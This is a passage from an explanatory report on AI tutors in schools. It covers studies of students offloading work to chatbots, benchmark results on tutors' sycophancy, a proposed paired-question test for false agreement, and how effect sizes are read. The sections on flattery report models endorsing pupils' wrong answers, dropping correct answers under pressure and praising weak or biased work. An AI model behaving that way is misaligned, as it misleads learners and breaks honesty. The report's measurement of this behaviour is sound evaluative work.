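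This is useful evidence that the Turkish result can also occur among adults who already have relevant skills, and it comes from a company that would benefit commercially from the opposite result. But the developers took the quiz right after the task, so it measured what they had learned that day, not whether using AI made them worse at learning the next library.

### A decade of mathematics homework

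*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of ALEKS records from 2015 to 2025. It compares word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which involve moving parts of a plot on the screen. If students were simply getting quicker at mathematics, their times should have fallen for both.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graphing problems. Over the next eleven quarters, the relative decline reached 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students, and 9.0% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use chatbots.

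The researchers then looked at a mathematics placement test from the same company that some students take at home and others take under supervision. The time students spent on its word problems fell by 11.6% at home but did not change under supervision. This is strong evidence that some students at home used outside AI for part of the work, although the records do not show which ones.

Evidence about learning comes from a much smaller set of answers. Rismanchian and colleagues used only questions that the program had assigned at random, to avoid distortion from how it otherwise chose them. That left 6,698 answers given under supervision. In these, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graphing problems, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a fall of this size would take students who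 had been getting 60% right to about 53%. At home, the odds rose by 85%, as they would if students were getting answers from a chatbot.

A fall in scores under supervision and a rise at home could have different causes, so Rismanchian and colleagues go too far in arguing that only AI use can readily explain the combination. Students could be cheating at home while something else lowers their word-problem scores under supervision. The supervised data begin in mid-2020, so many of the later students had been at school during the pandemic. If disrupted schooling harmed reading more than graphing, word-problem scores would fall under supervision even if nobody used AI for practice.

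The practice records and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who pasted homework were the ones who failed test questions. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The most likely explanation is still that some students learned less because they let AI do their practice, but how much less is uncertain.

Under supervision, students spent as long on word problems, relative to graphing problems, as students did before ChatGPT. They seem to have known less but put in similar effort, which is evidence against the more alarming idea that students have stopped trying. However, the test affected their college placement, and their effort could be different on an ordinary school day.

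Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything", but the data cover only mathematics. ALEKS added no AI tutoring of its own, so the data concern outside chatbots and are a poor guide to what a guarded tutor would do. The method will become less useful as chatbots get better at reading graphs and operating web pages, because students will be able to give them both kinds of problem.

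### What records of use can measure

Schools can look for offloading much sooner than they can test for dependence, because the software already records what pupils do. England now has rules on reporting offloading, so the choice of measure matters to companies as well as researchers. Three measures are especially common or easy to collect:

- **Requests for answers.** In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues counted a conversation as superficial if the student asked for the answer or merely repeated the question even once. This is simple to apply, but it treats a student who asks for one answer after twenty minutes of effort like a student who asks for all of them.
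- **Attempts before help.** A pupil who tries a problem before asking for help has at least engaged with it. But if the software demands an attempt first, pupils can type anything to unlock the help.
- **Pasted text.** Large blocks of text that appear all at once suggest copying. They could also be a student's own notes, moved from another document.

Such records can be more accurate than students' own accounts. At Middlebury, 17% of the students allowed to use AI said they had used it to draft text, but ChatGPT records showed that 29% had. However, the records cover only the tool that produced them. A guarded tutor's logs may show no requests for answers because pupils are getting them from ChatGPT on their phones.

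A high rate of help is not harmful in itself. Students in Turkey sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it, but the GPT Base students did worse in the exam. Judging the two products by how much help students took would have wrongly identified GPT Tutor as the more harmful one. Students may also ask for more help because the work is hard or because the tutor is helpful.

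Improving a measure taken from usage logs does not necessarily improve learning. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. Companies should therefore have to show that their measure of offloading predicts scores on unaided tests before they use it as evidence that a tutor is safe. A better measure would combine actions such as whether a pupil tried the problem, what kind of help followed, and whether the pupil then solved a similar problem alone.

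### When handing work over is sensible

To judge whether a drop in an unaided score is a harm, we need to know whether the pupil was supposed to learn the skill that the tool took over. Schools often let pupils offload some of their thinking. In a physics lesson on forces, for example, a pupil uses a calculator for the long division. Some pupils may become slower at division, and a teacher could reasonably accept that in return for more time on physics.

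Bastani and colleagues accept the comparison with calculators but say that ChatGPT can take over a much wider range of skills and is often wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than those available in 2023. This brings them closer to calculators in reliability, but it also widens the range of skills they can take over.

Rismanchian and colleagues distinguish offloading from what other researchers call "cognitive surrender". Someone who uses a calculator still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense, while someone who pastes a whole problem into an AI tool and copies the answer gives up those decisions too. The distinction is helpful but doesn't settle every case. For example, a student who asks AI to draft an essay, then checks every claim and rewrites half of it, has handed over a large part of the work but kept much of the judgement.

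The Middlebury experiment may be an example of sensible offloading. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading, and they knew at least as much about the subject a week later. If the assignment had been meant to teach them to write, the same change might have been a loss. Their unaided essays were no worse, but a result from one essay may not hold for a whole writing course.

A school would first have to decide which skills pupils must keep and which they may hand over to the tool before it could tell useful offloading from harm. A trial could then give pupils who had used AI and pupils who hadn't an unaided test of the essential skills, to detect harm, and a harder task with the tool available to everyone, to see whether the time saved had led to any gain. Suppose the pupils who had used AI were worse at long division, but set up a physics problem without help as well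 as the others and solved complicated problems better with the tool. That would be a good trade-off for a physics teacher. It would be a bad one if they could no longer set up the problem without help, even if their assisted answers were perfect.

The harder task should include some wrong answers from the AI, to see whether pupils notice them. Students in Turkey copied the AI's arithmetic errors, though many could have corrected them, and relying on the tool is risky for anyone who cannot or does not check it. Repeating the unaided test after some months without the tool would show whether any loss was temporary.

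England's Education Endowment Foundation has had a £2.5 million fund for research on offloading since 2026. Its best use would be a trial that follows pupils for at least a school year and includes periods when nobody has the tool. None of these researchers waited more than six or seven weeks to test what students remembered, but a pupil who starts using a chatbot at eleven may have seven more years of school.

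## Flattering and mistaken feedback, and how to test for it

Suppose a pupil types "I got 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. Is that right?" The answer is 5/6, and the pupil has added the tops and bottoms separately. A tutor that can't do the sum may agree by mistake. Other tutors give sycophantic feedback, agreeing with 2/5 because the pupil suggested it, even though they would give 5/6 if simply asked for the sum.

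A tutor can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the pupil disagrees. For example, it answers 5/6, the pupil replies "my notes say 2/5", and the tutor apologises and accepts the notes. This can also hurt pupils who are right, if they doubt their work and the tutor agrees that it is wrong. In essays, where there is no single right answer, the tutor can praise weak writing. Each fault needs its own test, because a tutor that keeps to its correct answers on fractions may still praise every essay as excellent.

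Learners can't easily notice any of this, since a pupil who could tell that 2/5 was wrong would not have needed to ask. Yet in a survey of engineering students at Boston University, 84.2% said they could judge whether an AI solution was correct (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026, *TrussTutor-Bench*).

### How training produces agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns from example conversations. In the last stage, preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people chose. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people often chose well-written sycophantic replies, as did the software that developers use to imitate human choices. For years, this pattern was the standard explanation of sycophancy.

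Preference training probably explains only part of why models are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Commercial models are much larger and their makers may rely more on users' approval, so these results don't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy in those models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

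Even good teaching examples can train a model to accept wrong answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. It then confirmed wrong answers too. A company that trains its tutor on transcripts of successful lessons could have the same problem. England now has rules against manipulation in school products, but Davies warns in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many products run on models "tuned towards sycophancy and fast answers".

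### How often tutors give way

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each in five versions. In one version, the simulated student mentioned no answer. In the other four, the student asked about one option or hesitated between two, with or without the right answer among the options mentioned.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned only wrong answers, and rose by almost as much when the student suggested the right one. The larger GPT-4.1 started at 84%, and in 6.2% of cases it switched to an option the student had mentioned. Because a right suggestion raises accuracy, a company that tests its tutor only on correct student work will overestimate the tutor's accuracy. Arvin made the models reply with a single letter,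 with no room for working, and all five are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to a tutor on sale today.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested AI tutors in short conversations. A simulated pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The full set has 360 misconceptions from six subjects, each in nine versions that vary the pupil's confidence and the kind of pressure. In the 2,268 conversations reserved for the final test, GPT-5.2 endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.2% of its last replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%.

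The two models' totals are nearly equal, but their weaknesses differ. GPT-5.2 failed most often when the pupil pleaded not to be told they were wrong (18.1%) and least often when the pupil used advanced jargon (7.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 17.9% of the jargon conversations but only 8.9% of the pleading ones. A school that saw only the totals would not know which pupils were more at risk with each model.

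The 14% may also be too low. Two language models judged the replies first, and one of them, GPT-5.2, did not flag any of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci then read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also read 98 replies that both judges had passed and classed ten as sycophantic. If the same share of all the passed replies were sycophantic, the true rate would be about 23%. But Kasneci and Kasneci had also devised the test, and other readers might draw the line between tact and sycophancy elsewhere.

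Automatic judges can be too harsh as well. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 11.6% of answers to factual questions as both correct and endorsing the misconception. One of these answers was that camels store fat in their humps, not water. Two other judges almost never gave both labels to the same answer. A sycophancy rate means little unless the company also names the judge and reports how often people agreed with it.

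Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen newer models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problem alone. It then received a correct student solution with a message insisting that the work was wrong and that friends, the professor and the textbook all disagreed with it. The results for six of the models show that skill at solving problems is a poor guide to what happens next:

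| Model | Problems solved alone | Correct student work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Among the problems each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct work 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 50% of the time. When the student's work contained an error and the student asked neutrally whether it was right, every model located the error in at least 90% of cases. The test did not include a neutral question about correct work, so we can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that finds fault with everything.

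The best models have quickly become better at handling false premises in mathematics. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false. GPT-5 produced a bogus proof for 28.5% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, run a harder test built from claims that recent research has refuted. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof; 77 identified the claim as false, and the other 91 acknowledged that the model could not prove it.

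Yet Gemini 4 Argon, the model most resistant to flattery on trusses, scored only 39.8% in the October edition of that test. A model that always replied that it couldn't prove the claim would have scored 66.7%. Resistance to flattery evidently does not carry over from one setting to another, so a school needs results for its own subjects and for messages like those its pupils send.

Flattery in marking is harder to count because researchers have no answer key showing when praise is deserved. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a model opening its comments on incorrect statistics answers with "Good work". *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a tutor warmly repeated a student's mistaken claim that ice freezes at 32°C.

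### What flattery does to learners

Very few experiments have measured whether sycophantic feedback harms learning. In the largest of those described here, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 adults to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, people guessed the rule and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences were random even numbers.

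The chatbot tended to pick examples that fitted the person's guess. Suppose someone thinks the rules "goes up in twos" and "all even" are equally likely, and that one in ten all-even sequences goes up in twos. If 8-10-12 were a random example of the true rule, it would be ten times as probable under "goes up in twos", so this person should favour that rule by 10 to 1. A second such example would make the odds 100 to 1. But the chatbot chose both examples to match the guess, so they are no evidence for it. People using the ordinary chatbot still became more confident, by about as much as those whose chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic.

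An audit that counts factual errors, like the one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, would miss the problem, because every sequence the chatbot showed could be correct. Warm language does not seem to have caused the problem. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the ordinary version.

In a study closer to real coursework, Bo and colleagues gave 24 students who were new to machine learning two faulty programs to fix, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, students kept more of their misconceptions and fixed the program less well. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both as equally helpful. The researchers had built the sycophantic version to agree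 with mistakes, so the experiment shows what strong flattery can do but doesn't measure the effects of an ordinary tutor.

Neither study involved school pupils, tested learners weeks later, or measured whether flattered learners give up sooner. Kasneci and Kasneci say they have not shown that their tutors' failures leave lasting misconceptions. It is reasonable to expect harm when a tutor tells a pupil that a wrong method is right, but nobody yet knows how much a given rate of false agreement reduces learning.

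### Why students' satisfaction is weak evidence

Companies often report that pupils enjoy their tutor and find it helpful. Walker and colleagues include several trials in which students' opinions and their test results did not match:

| Who took part | What students thought | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 344 pupils aged 14 to 15 in England | Preferred a chatbot to taking notes and found it more helpful | Less with the chatbot alone |
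| 124 US-recruited adults with a biology major | Found two conversational AI tools easier and more engaging than a textbook search | Least with the text-only AI tool |
| 199 US college students | Felt more encouraged by feedback that gave hints before answers | Less than with immediate answers |
| 197 US college students | Found AI feedback clearer and more motivating than a teacher's | About the same |
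| 50 student teachers in Germany | Enjoyed a chatbot more than Excel | No clear difference |

The English trial is the strongest evidence because pupils preferred the method that taught them least. The German trial is much weaker evidence because 50 people are too few to rule out a useful gain. None of these trials shows that students liked the AI because it flattered them, since they may have liked it because it was less work.

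A survey that asks pupils whether they like a tutor could reward flattery. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more eager to use the chatbot again. A school has good reason to ask the question, because pupils who hate a tutor won't use it. But their answers aren't evidence that they are learning, and a company that tunes its tutor to raise its survey scores could make the feedback worse.

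### When praise helps

Good teachers praise imperfect work, so a test that penalised all praise would penalise them too. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that AI judges rejected some teachers' comments on essays because the praise was personal. One teacher had written "I love that you stay in contact with the library." The pupil learns nothing about writing from that comment, but it may keep them willing to read the rest of the feedback.

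Kasneci and Kasneci accept that blunt correction puts some learners off, and that a tutor can reasonably follow a teacher's notation or hedge a little. They count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially obscures a mistake that the tutor should have corrected.

Research on praise supports separating encouragement from the assessment of the work. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that praise works best when it is truthful, specific and about effort. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) adds that praise can lower motivation, mainly when teachers praise a pupil's ability or character. In a 2007 review of feedback that is still a standard reference, John Hattie and Helen Timperley argued that praise often draws attention away from the task.

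The tutor could therefore tell the pupil who got 2/5, "Checking this was a good idea. Try your method on 1/2 + 1/2 and see whether you get 1." The method gives 2/4, so the pupil can see that something is wrong. This feedback is encouraging without implying that the answer was right.

*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing tutor designed this way. It praises particular sentences, explains what they achieve, and offers slightly more suggestions than compliments. Participants rated this balance above every other quality of the feedback, but their ratings, too, are only evidence of satisfaction.

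Praise from software may also motivate pupils less than praise from a teacher. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a study in which knowing that an AI had written feedback changed how genuine students thought it was. In a trial that Walker and colleagues include, 148 adults received AI feedback labelled as either human or AI, and the label made no clear difference to their engagement. A company that defends generous praise as motivating should have to show that pupils attempt more or revise more because of it.

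### A test with paired questions

A buyer can measure false agreement without a classroom trial. The method below extends a three-part check in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. All the numbers in the method are invented.

Take 200 mathematics questions and put each to the tutor three times, in separate conversations. The first version includes no student answer. In the second, the student gives the correct answer and asks whether it is right. In the third, the student gives a wrong answer that comes from a common mistake, such as 2/5 for the fractions, and asks the same thing. Two rates follow:

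false-agreement rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

false-correction rate = correct answers rejected ÷ correct answers shown

| Tutor | False agreement | False correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Tutor B | 12 of 200 (6%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| A tutor that always agrees | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| A tutor that always disagrees | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

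The tutor that always disagrees would score best if we measured only false agreement. Measuring false corrections too reveals its flaw and shows that Tutor B avoids flattery partly by finding fault with good work.

The version without a student answer helps separate flattery from ignorance. Suppose Tutor A solves 180 of the 200 questions by itself. It accepts the wrong answer on 27 of those 180 (15%) and on 13 of the 20 it can't solve (65%). The 15% is the better measure of sycophancy, because the tutor had produced the right answer to those 180 questions by itself. Models vary from one run to the next, so some of the 27 could be chance errors. Repeating the questions several times without the student's answer would show how many to expect.

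If a tutor scores 20% on a test of 200 questions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. A difference between 20% and 17% is therefore not a good reason for a buyer to choose one tutor over another.

Tutor A corrected 160 of the wrong answers at first. The student then pressures the tutor by objecting to each correction without giving a reason, and the tutor abandons 24 of them (15%). In a second copy of the same conversations, the student only says "Please check that again", and the tutor abandons 8 (5%). The objection itself therefore accounts for about ten percentage points. The truss test lacked this neutral control.

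If the student objects again and the tutor withdraws another 16 corrections, it has accepted 80 of the 200 wrong answers, and its false-agreement rate has doubled from 20% to 40% in two messages. The same test should include students who doubt correct work and students who give a valid reason why the tutor is wrong, because otherwise a tutor could pass by never revising its judgments.

The objections need several wordings, because some wordings put more pressure on the tutor than others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven wordings, with 1,000 questions for each. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) has a useful example, in which the student says that a teaching assistant found something wrong but does not say what. This adds authority to the objection but no evidence.

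For essays, testers can plant weaknesses instead of wrong answers. They could take 100 sound essays and make a copy of each with the supporting evidence removed. If the tutor calls 90 of the originals and 70 of the weakened copies "strong", then 70 of the 160 essays it praised had no supporting evidence, and its praise is a very poor guide to whether an essay is sound. Human readers should also check a sample of the comments. They could use the five-point scale in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which gives top marks to praise that is specific and in proportion to the work.

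### Younger pupils and weaker writers

A tutor that passes a test written in fluent messages may fail when the messages read like a nine-year-old's. Testers can check this by rewriting each student message with simpler words, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation, while keeping the mathematics the same. Suppose Tutor A accepts 40 wrong answers in the original messages and 58 in the rewritten ones, with 26 newly accepted and 8 newly rejected. If the writing made no difference, those 34 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tests. Tutor A is therefore more likely to mislead pupils who write badly.

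The essay test should also check whether feedback changes with what the tutor has been told about the pupil. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) gave language models the same essays with different descriptions of the writer. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. A pupil in one of these groups could not tell from the comments alone that a classmate would have received more help with the same essay.

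Weaker pupils can also lose out when a tutor treats everyone alike, because they give more wrong answers that the tutor might accept. At Tutor A's original rates, 1,000 answers from a pupil who is right 80% of the time produce 40 false agreements and 40 false corrections. For a pupil who is right 40% of the time, they produce 120 false agreements and 20 false corrections, so the tutor tells the weaker pupil three times as often that a wrong answer is right.

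## How large is the effect, and is that a lot

A sound trial can find a real gain that is still too small to be worth paying for. The effect sizes in the earlier sections are based on this formula:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation depends on which pupils took the test. Suppose a tutor adds five points to every pupil's mathematics score. Across a whole district, where scores have an SD of 20 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD. In the district's remedial classes, where all the pupils started with low scores, the SD is only 10 points, so the effect is 0.50 SD. A company could truthfully quote either figure for the same five-point gain.

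For the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low give the second-year gain as 0.084 SD when they divide by the spread among all pupils in the study schools, and as 0.116 SD when they divide by the spread among the remedial comparison pupils. Both figures describe the same gain, so the larger one is no more impressive. The spread among all pupils is usually better for comparing programmes, because school systems differ in whom they put in remedial classes.

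### Small, medium and large

The oldest benchmarks come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Center for Global Development points out that Cohen took them from social psychology experiments done more than 50 years ago, mostly with American university students. An experimenter can often produce a big difference in an hour in a laboratory, but raising a school's mathematics results over a year is much harder.

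John Hattie set a different threshold in his 2009 book *Visible Learning*, which combined more than 800 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). The average effect was 0.40 SD. Hattie reasoned that because almost everything schools try has some benefit, schools should look for methods that beat the average. Many school leaders came to treat 0.40 as a pass mark.

Critics object that this average mixes two kinds of measurement. Some studies compared pupils with a similar group, but others only compared the same pupils before and after. If the invented class went from 56 to 60 points during a year of ordinary lessons, a before-and-after study would report an effect of 0.40 SD for a tutor that did nothing. Many studies were also small or used tests the researchers had written themselves, and both tend to produce larger effects.

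Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, built a scale from nearly 750 randomised trials in education. The median effect was 0.10 SD, and only one trial in ten reached 0.47. Kraft divided the results roughly into thirds and called effects under 0.05 SD small, those from 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and those of 0.20 or more large. The scale applies to studies that can establish cause and effect and use standardised tests.

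Kraft argues that the older benchmarks led researchers to plan trials too small to detect realistic effects, and led policymakers to dismiss programmes that were better than the alternatives because their effects looked small by Cohen's standards. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, adds that 36% of trial effects were below 0.05 SD, and that many more failures have probably never been published. This undermines Hattie's premise that almost everything works.

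The choice of benchmark can completely change the verdict on a tutor:

| Result | Cohen | Hattie | Kraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, 0.06 to 0.08 SD | Less than small | Fails | Medium |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone, 0.26 SD | Small | Fails | Large |
| Human tutoring, 0.29 to 0.37 SD | Small | Fails | Large |

A school that required an effect of at least 0.40 SD would reject the average human tutoring programme, which is among the most effective interventions researchers have tested. Kraft's scale is the best guide for a buyer, but it only compares a programme with others, so an effect can count as large because most programmes achieve very little.

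A single label also leaves out the uncertainty in an estimate. The margin of error for the Sierra Leone estimate runs from 0.027 SD, which is small on Kraft's scale, to 0.488 SD, which would be larger than the effects in nine-tenths of the trials Kraft collected.

Companies also apply this kind of ranking to evidence that may not qualify for it. Goblins reports an effect of 0.20 SD at a charter high school and describes it as "in the top third of all studied education programs". But the company's figures compare users with non-users, and the result should not be ranked on Kraft's scale unless something like a lottery decided who used Goblins.

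### Where "two sigma" came from

Discussions of AI tutors also include much larger numbers. In a 1984 paper, Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class. He called this "2 sigma", after the Greek letter for the standard deviation. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* illustrates such a gain with a year group of a couple of hundred. A pupil ranked 100th out of 200 would reach the level of the pupil ranked about fifth.

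Bloom's figures came from the doctoral research of two students, Anania and Burke, who taught children in grades 4, 5 and 8 about probability or mapmaking for three weeks. One group had ordinary lessons in classes of about 30. A second group had similar lessons with regular short tests, and pupils got help with their mistakes before taking a second version of each test. Bloom called this mastery learning. A third group had the same tests and corrections but worked with a tutor, alone or in twos and threes.

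The mastery classes had no tutors but still finished about one standard deviation ahead of the ordinary classes, so about half of the two-sigma gain did not depend on tutoring. The corrections also gave pupils extra learning time. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, stresses that the programme "wasn't just tutoring" and that nobody has replicated the result.

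The two-standard-deviation figure has nevertheless become part of the case for AI tutors. mathchops, in *A Lesson For AI Tutors*, quotes a 2023 talk in which Sal Khan said one-to-one tutoring could produce an improvement of that size. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same figure that year for the difference between tutoring and classroom teaching. Google DeepMind was more careful in 2025, saying only that tutoring is widely considered "the gold standard for personalized education".

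None of the 96 tutoring studies in a 2020 review found the two-sigma effect that Bloom reported, and their average was 0.37 SD. The SCALE Initiative takes its range of 0.29 to 0.37 SD from a 2026 synthesis of such reviews by Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson. A gain in that range moves an average pupil to about the 61st to 64th percentile, whereas Bloom's would move them to the 98th. The smaller gain is still large by the standards of education research. Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* defends tutoring using these later studies, which do not depend on Bloom's paper.

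mathchops objects that none of the 96 studies tested professionals with years of full-time tutoring experience, so the best human tutors may achieve more than the average suggests. That is plausible. But school systems already struggle to staff tutoring programmes, and the average is a better guide to what they could get instead of an AI tutor.

If a company promises half the benefit of a human tutor, a buyer who believes Bloom's figure will expect a gain of one standard deviation, but half the benefit is only 0.15 to 0.19 SD according to the reviews.

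### What makes an effect size bigger

In 2016, Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin examined 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on researcher-made tests as on independent tests, in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents.

Researchers who write their own test tend to ask about exactly what the tutor taught. Suppose a tutor covers only fractions and raises pupils' scores by two marks on a 20-mark fractions test. If the SD is four marks, the effect is 0.50 SD. Suppose the same questions also appear in a 100-mark end-of-year test that covers five topics and has an SD of 16 marks. Pupils gain the same two marks, but the effect is 0.125 SD. Both results are correct, but a school that wants better mathematics overall should look at the second.

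Google avoided part of this problem in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* cites Cheung and Slavin's work, and the researchers hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the mathematics tests. The Tennessee researchers used MAP, a commercial test the district already gave to everyone. But Khan Academy also used pupils' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may have matched that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state's own test, which has no link to Khan Academy.

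Small trials produce exaggerated results because chance has more influence on them and people are more likely to publish successes. Suppose many research teams each test the same tutor on 50 pupils, giving it to half of them, and the true effect is 0.10 SD. Only about one team in twenty will find a statistically significant benefit, because in a trial this small the estimated benefit must be at least 0.55 SD to be significant. If only the significant results appear in journals, readers will think the tutor is more than five times as effective as it is.

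A short study often covers a narrow topic that is new to everyone, and the test comes before pupils have had time to forget. The comparison group may also not have been taught the topic yet. Over a full year, that group's teachers would cover the topic too, and the tutor's lead would shrink.

Adrian Simpson, who researches mathematics education at Durham University, argued in 2017 that effect sizes depend on a study's design as much as on the teaching. Researchers can get a different effect size from the same teaching by changing what the comparison group does, how varied the pupils are, or how closely the test matches the lessons. For example, a tutor might leave pupils five points ahead of those who had no lesson and three points ahead of those who had an ordinary one. Its effect would be 0.50 SD compared with no lesson in a group with an SD of 10, but 0.15 SD compared with an ordinary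 lesson in a group with an SD of 20.

Simpson thinks averaging many studies does not solve this problem, because these features are more common in research on some kinds of teaching than on others. Researchers can test a new way of giving feedback with a short quiz on one topic, but they usually have to judge a whole-school reform by broad examinations. A ranking of teaching methods such as Hattie's may therefore put feedback above the reform simply because feedback is easier to study in ways that produce large effect sizes.

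Simpson's argument is a strong reason not to rank AI tutors by the effect sizes in their brochures, but a much weaker objection to comparing two tutors tested on similar pupils, with the same exam and against the same alternative. In that case the buyer can ask for both gains in exam marks and doesn't need standard deviations.

### Months of learning

Few people have a feel for standard deviations, so researchers and companies often translate them into time:

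months of learning = 12 × effect size ÷ usual gain in a year

Everything then depends on the usual gain, as three claims from 2026 show:

| Study | Effect | Claimed equivalent | Months per SD | Usual yearly gain implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in Arizona | 0.11 SD | 3 months | 27 | 0.44 SD |
| Adaptive problem order in Taipei | 0.15 SD | 6 to 9 months | 40 to 60 | 0.20 to 0.30 SD |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | 0.258 SD | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 56 to 79 | 0.15 to 0.21 SD |

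The Sierra Leone gain would equal seven months instead of more than a year if it were converted at the Arizona rate. Converting the Arizona gain at the Sierra Leone rate would give six to nine months instead of three. Barshay reports Accelerate's conversion for Arizona but not the method behind it. If Accelerate counted a school year as nine months, the implied rate would be 0.33 SD a year, still higher than the other two.

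The rates differ partly because they are based on different learners. A 2008 study by Carolyn Hill and colleagues found that American children gain about one standard deviation (SD) a year in mathematics early in primary school, but only about 0.3 SD a year in middle school. An effect of 0.10 SD would equal just over a month of learning for a six-year-old but about four months for a twelve-year-old.

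The Sierra Leone rate matches a World Bank estimate for low- and middle-income countries, which *Five recent AI tutoring studies* describes as an estimate of progress in literacy. The estimate comes from a survey that related working-age adults' reading scores to their years of schooling, but Google's researchers used it to convert a mathematics gain among teenagers into years of schooling. Slow progress in ordinary schools also makes the result sound better, because the less pupils usually learn in a year, the more years a given gain equals.

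For Taipei, Chung and colleagues chose a range for faster-learning systems such as the United States and Finland. This was cautious because the rate for poorer countries would have converted 0.15 SD into nine to twelve months. But neither rate describes how fast people learn Python, and a beginner can learn a lot of it in one term. The course lasted only five months, and Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

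Converting the average into years of learning also makes an uncertain result sound precise. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* presents the result to the public as gains equivalent to "1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". That range covers only the uncertainty about the usual yearly gain. If it included the trial's own margin of error, the range would run from about a month and a half to more than three years.

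*Teaching with Gemini* also offers a better translation, in which an average pupil moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile. This doesn't require assuming how much pupils learn in a year. Researchers could also report how much the comparison group improved on the same test over the same period. If the comparison group gained two points and the tutor group gained three, readers could see that the tutor group had learned 50% more.

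### What a gain costs

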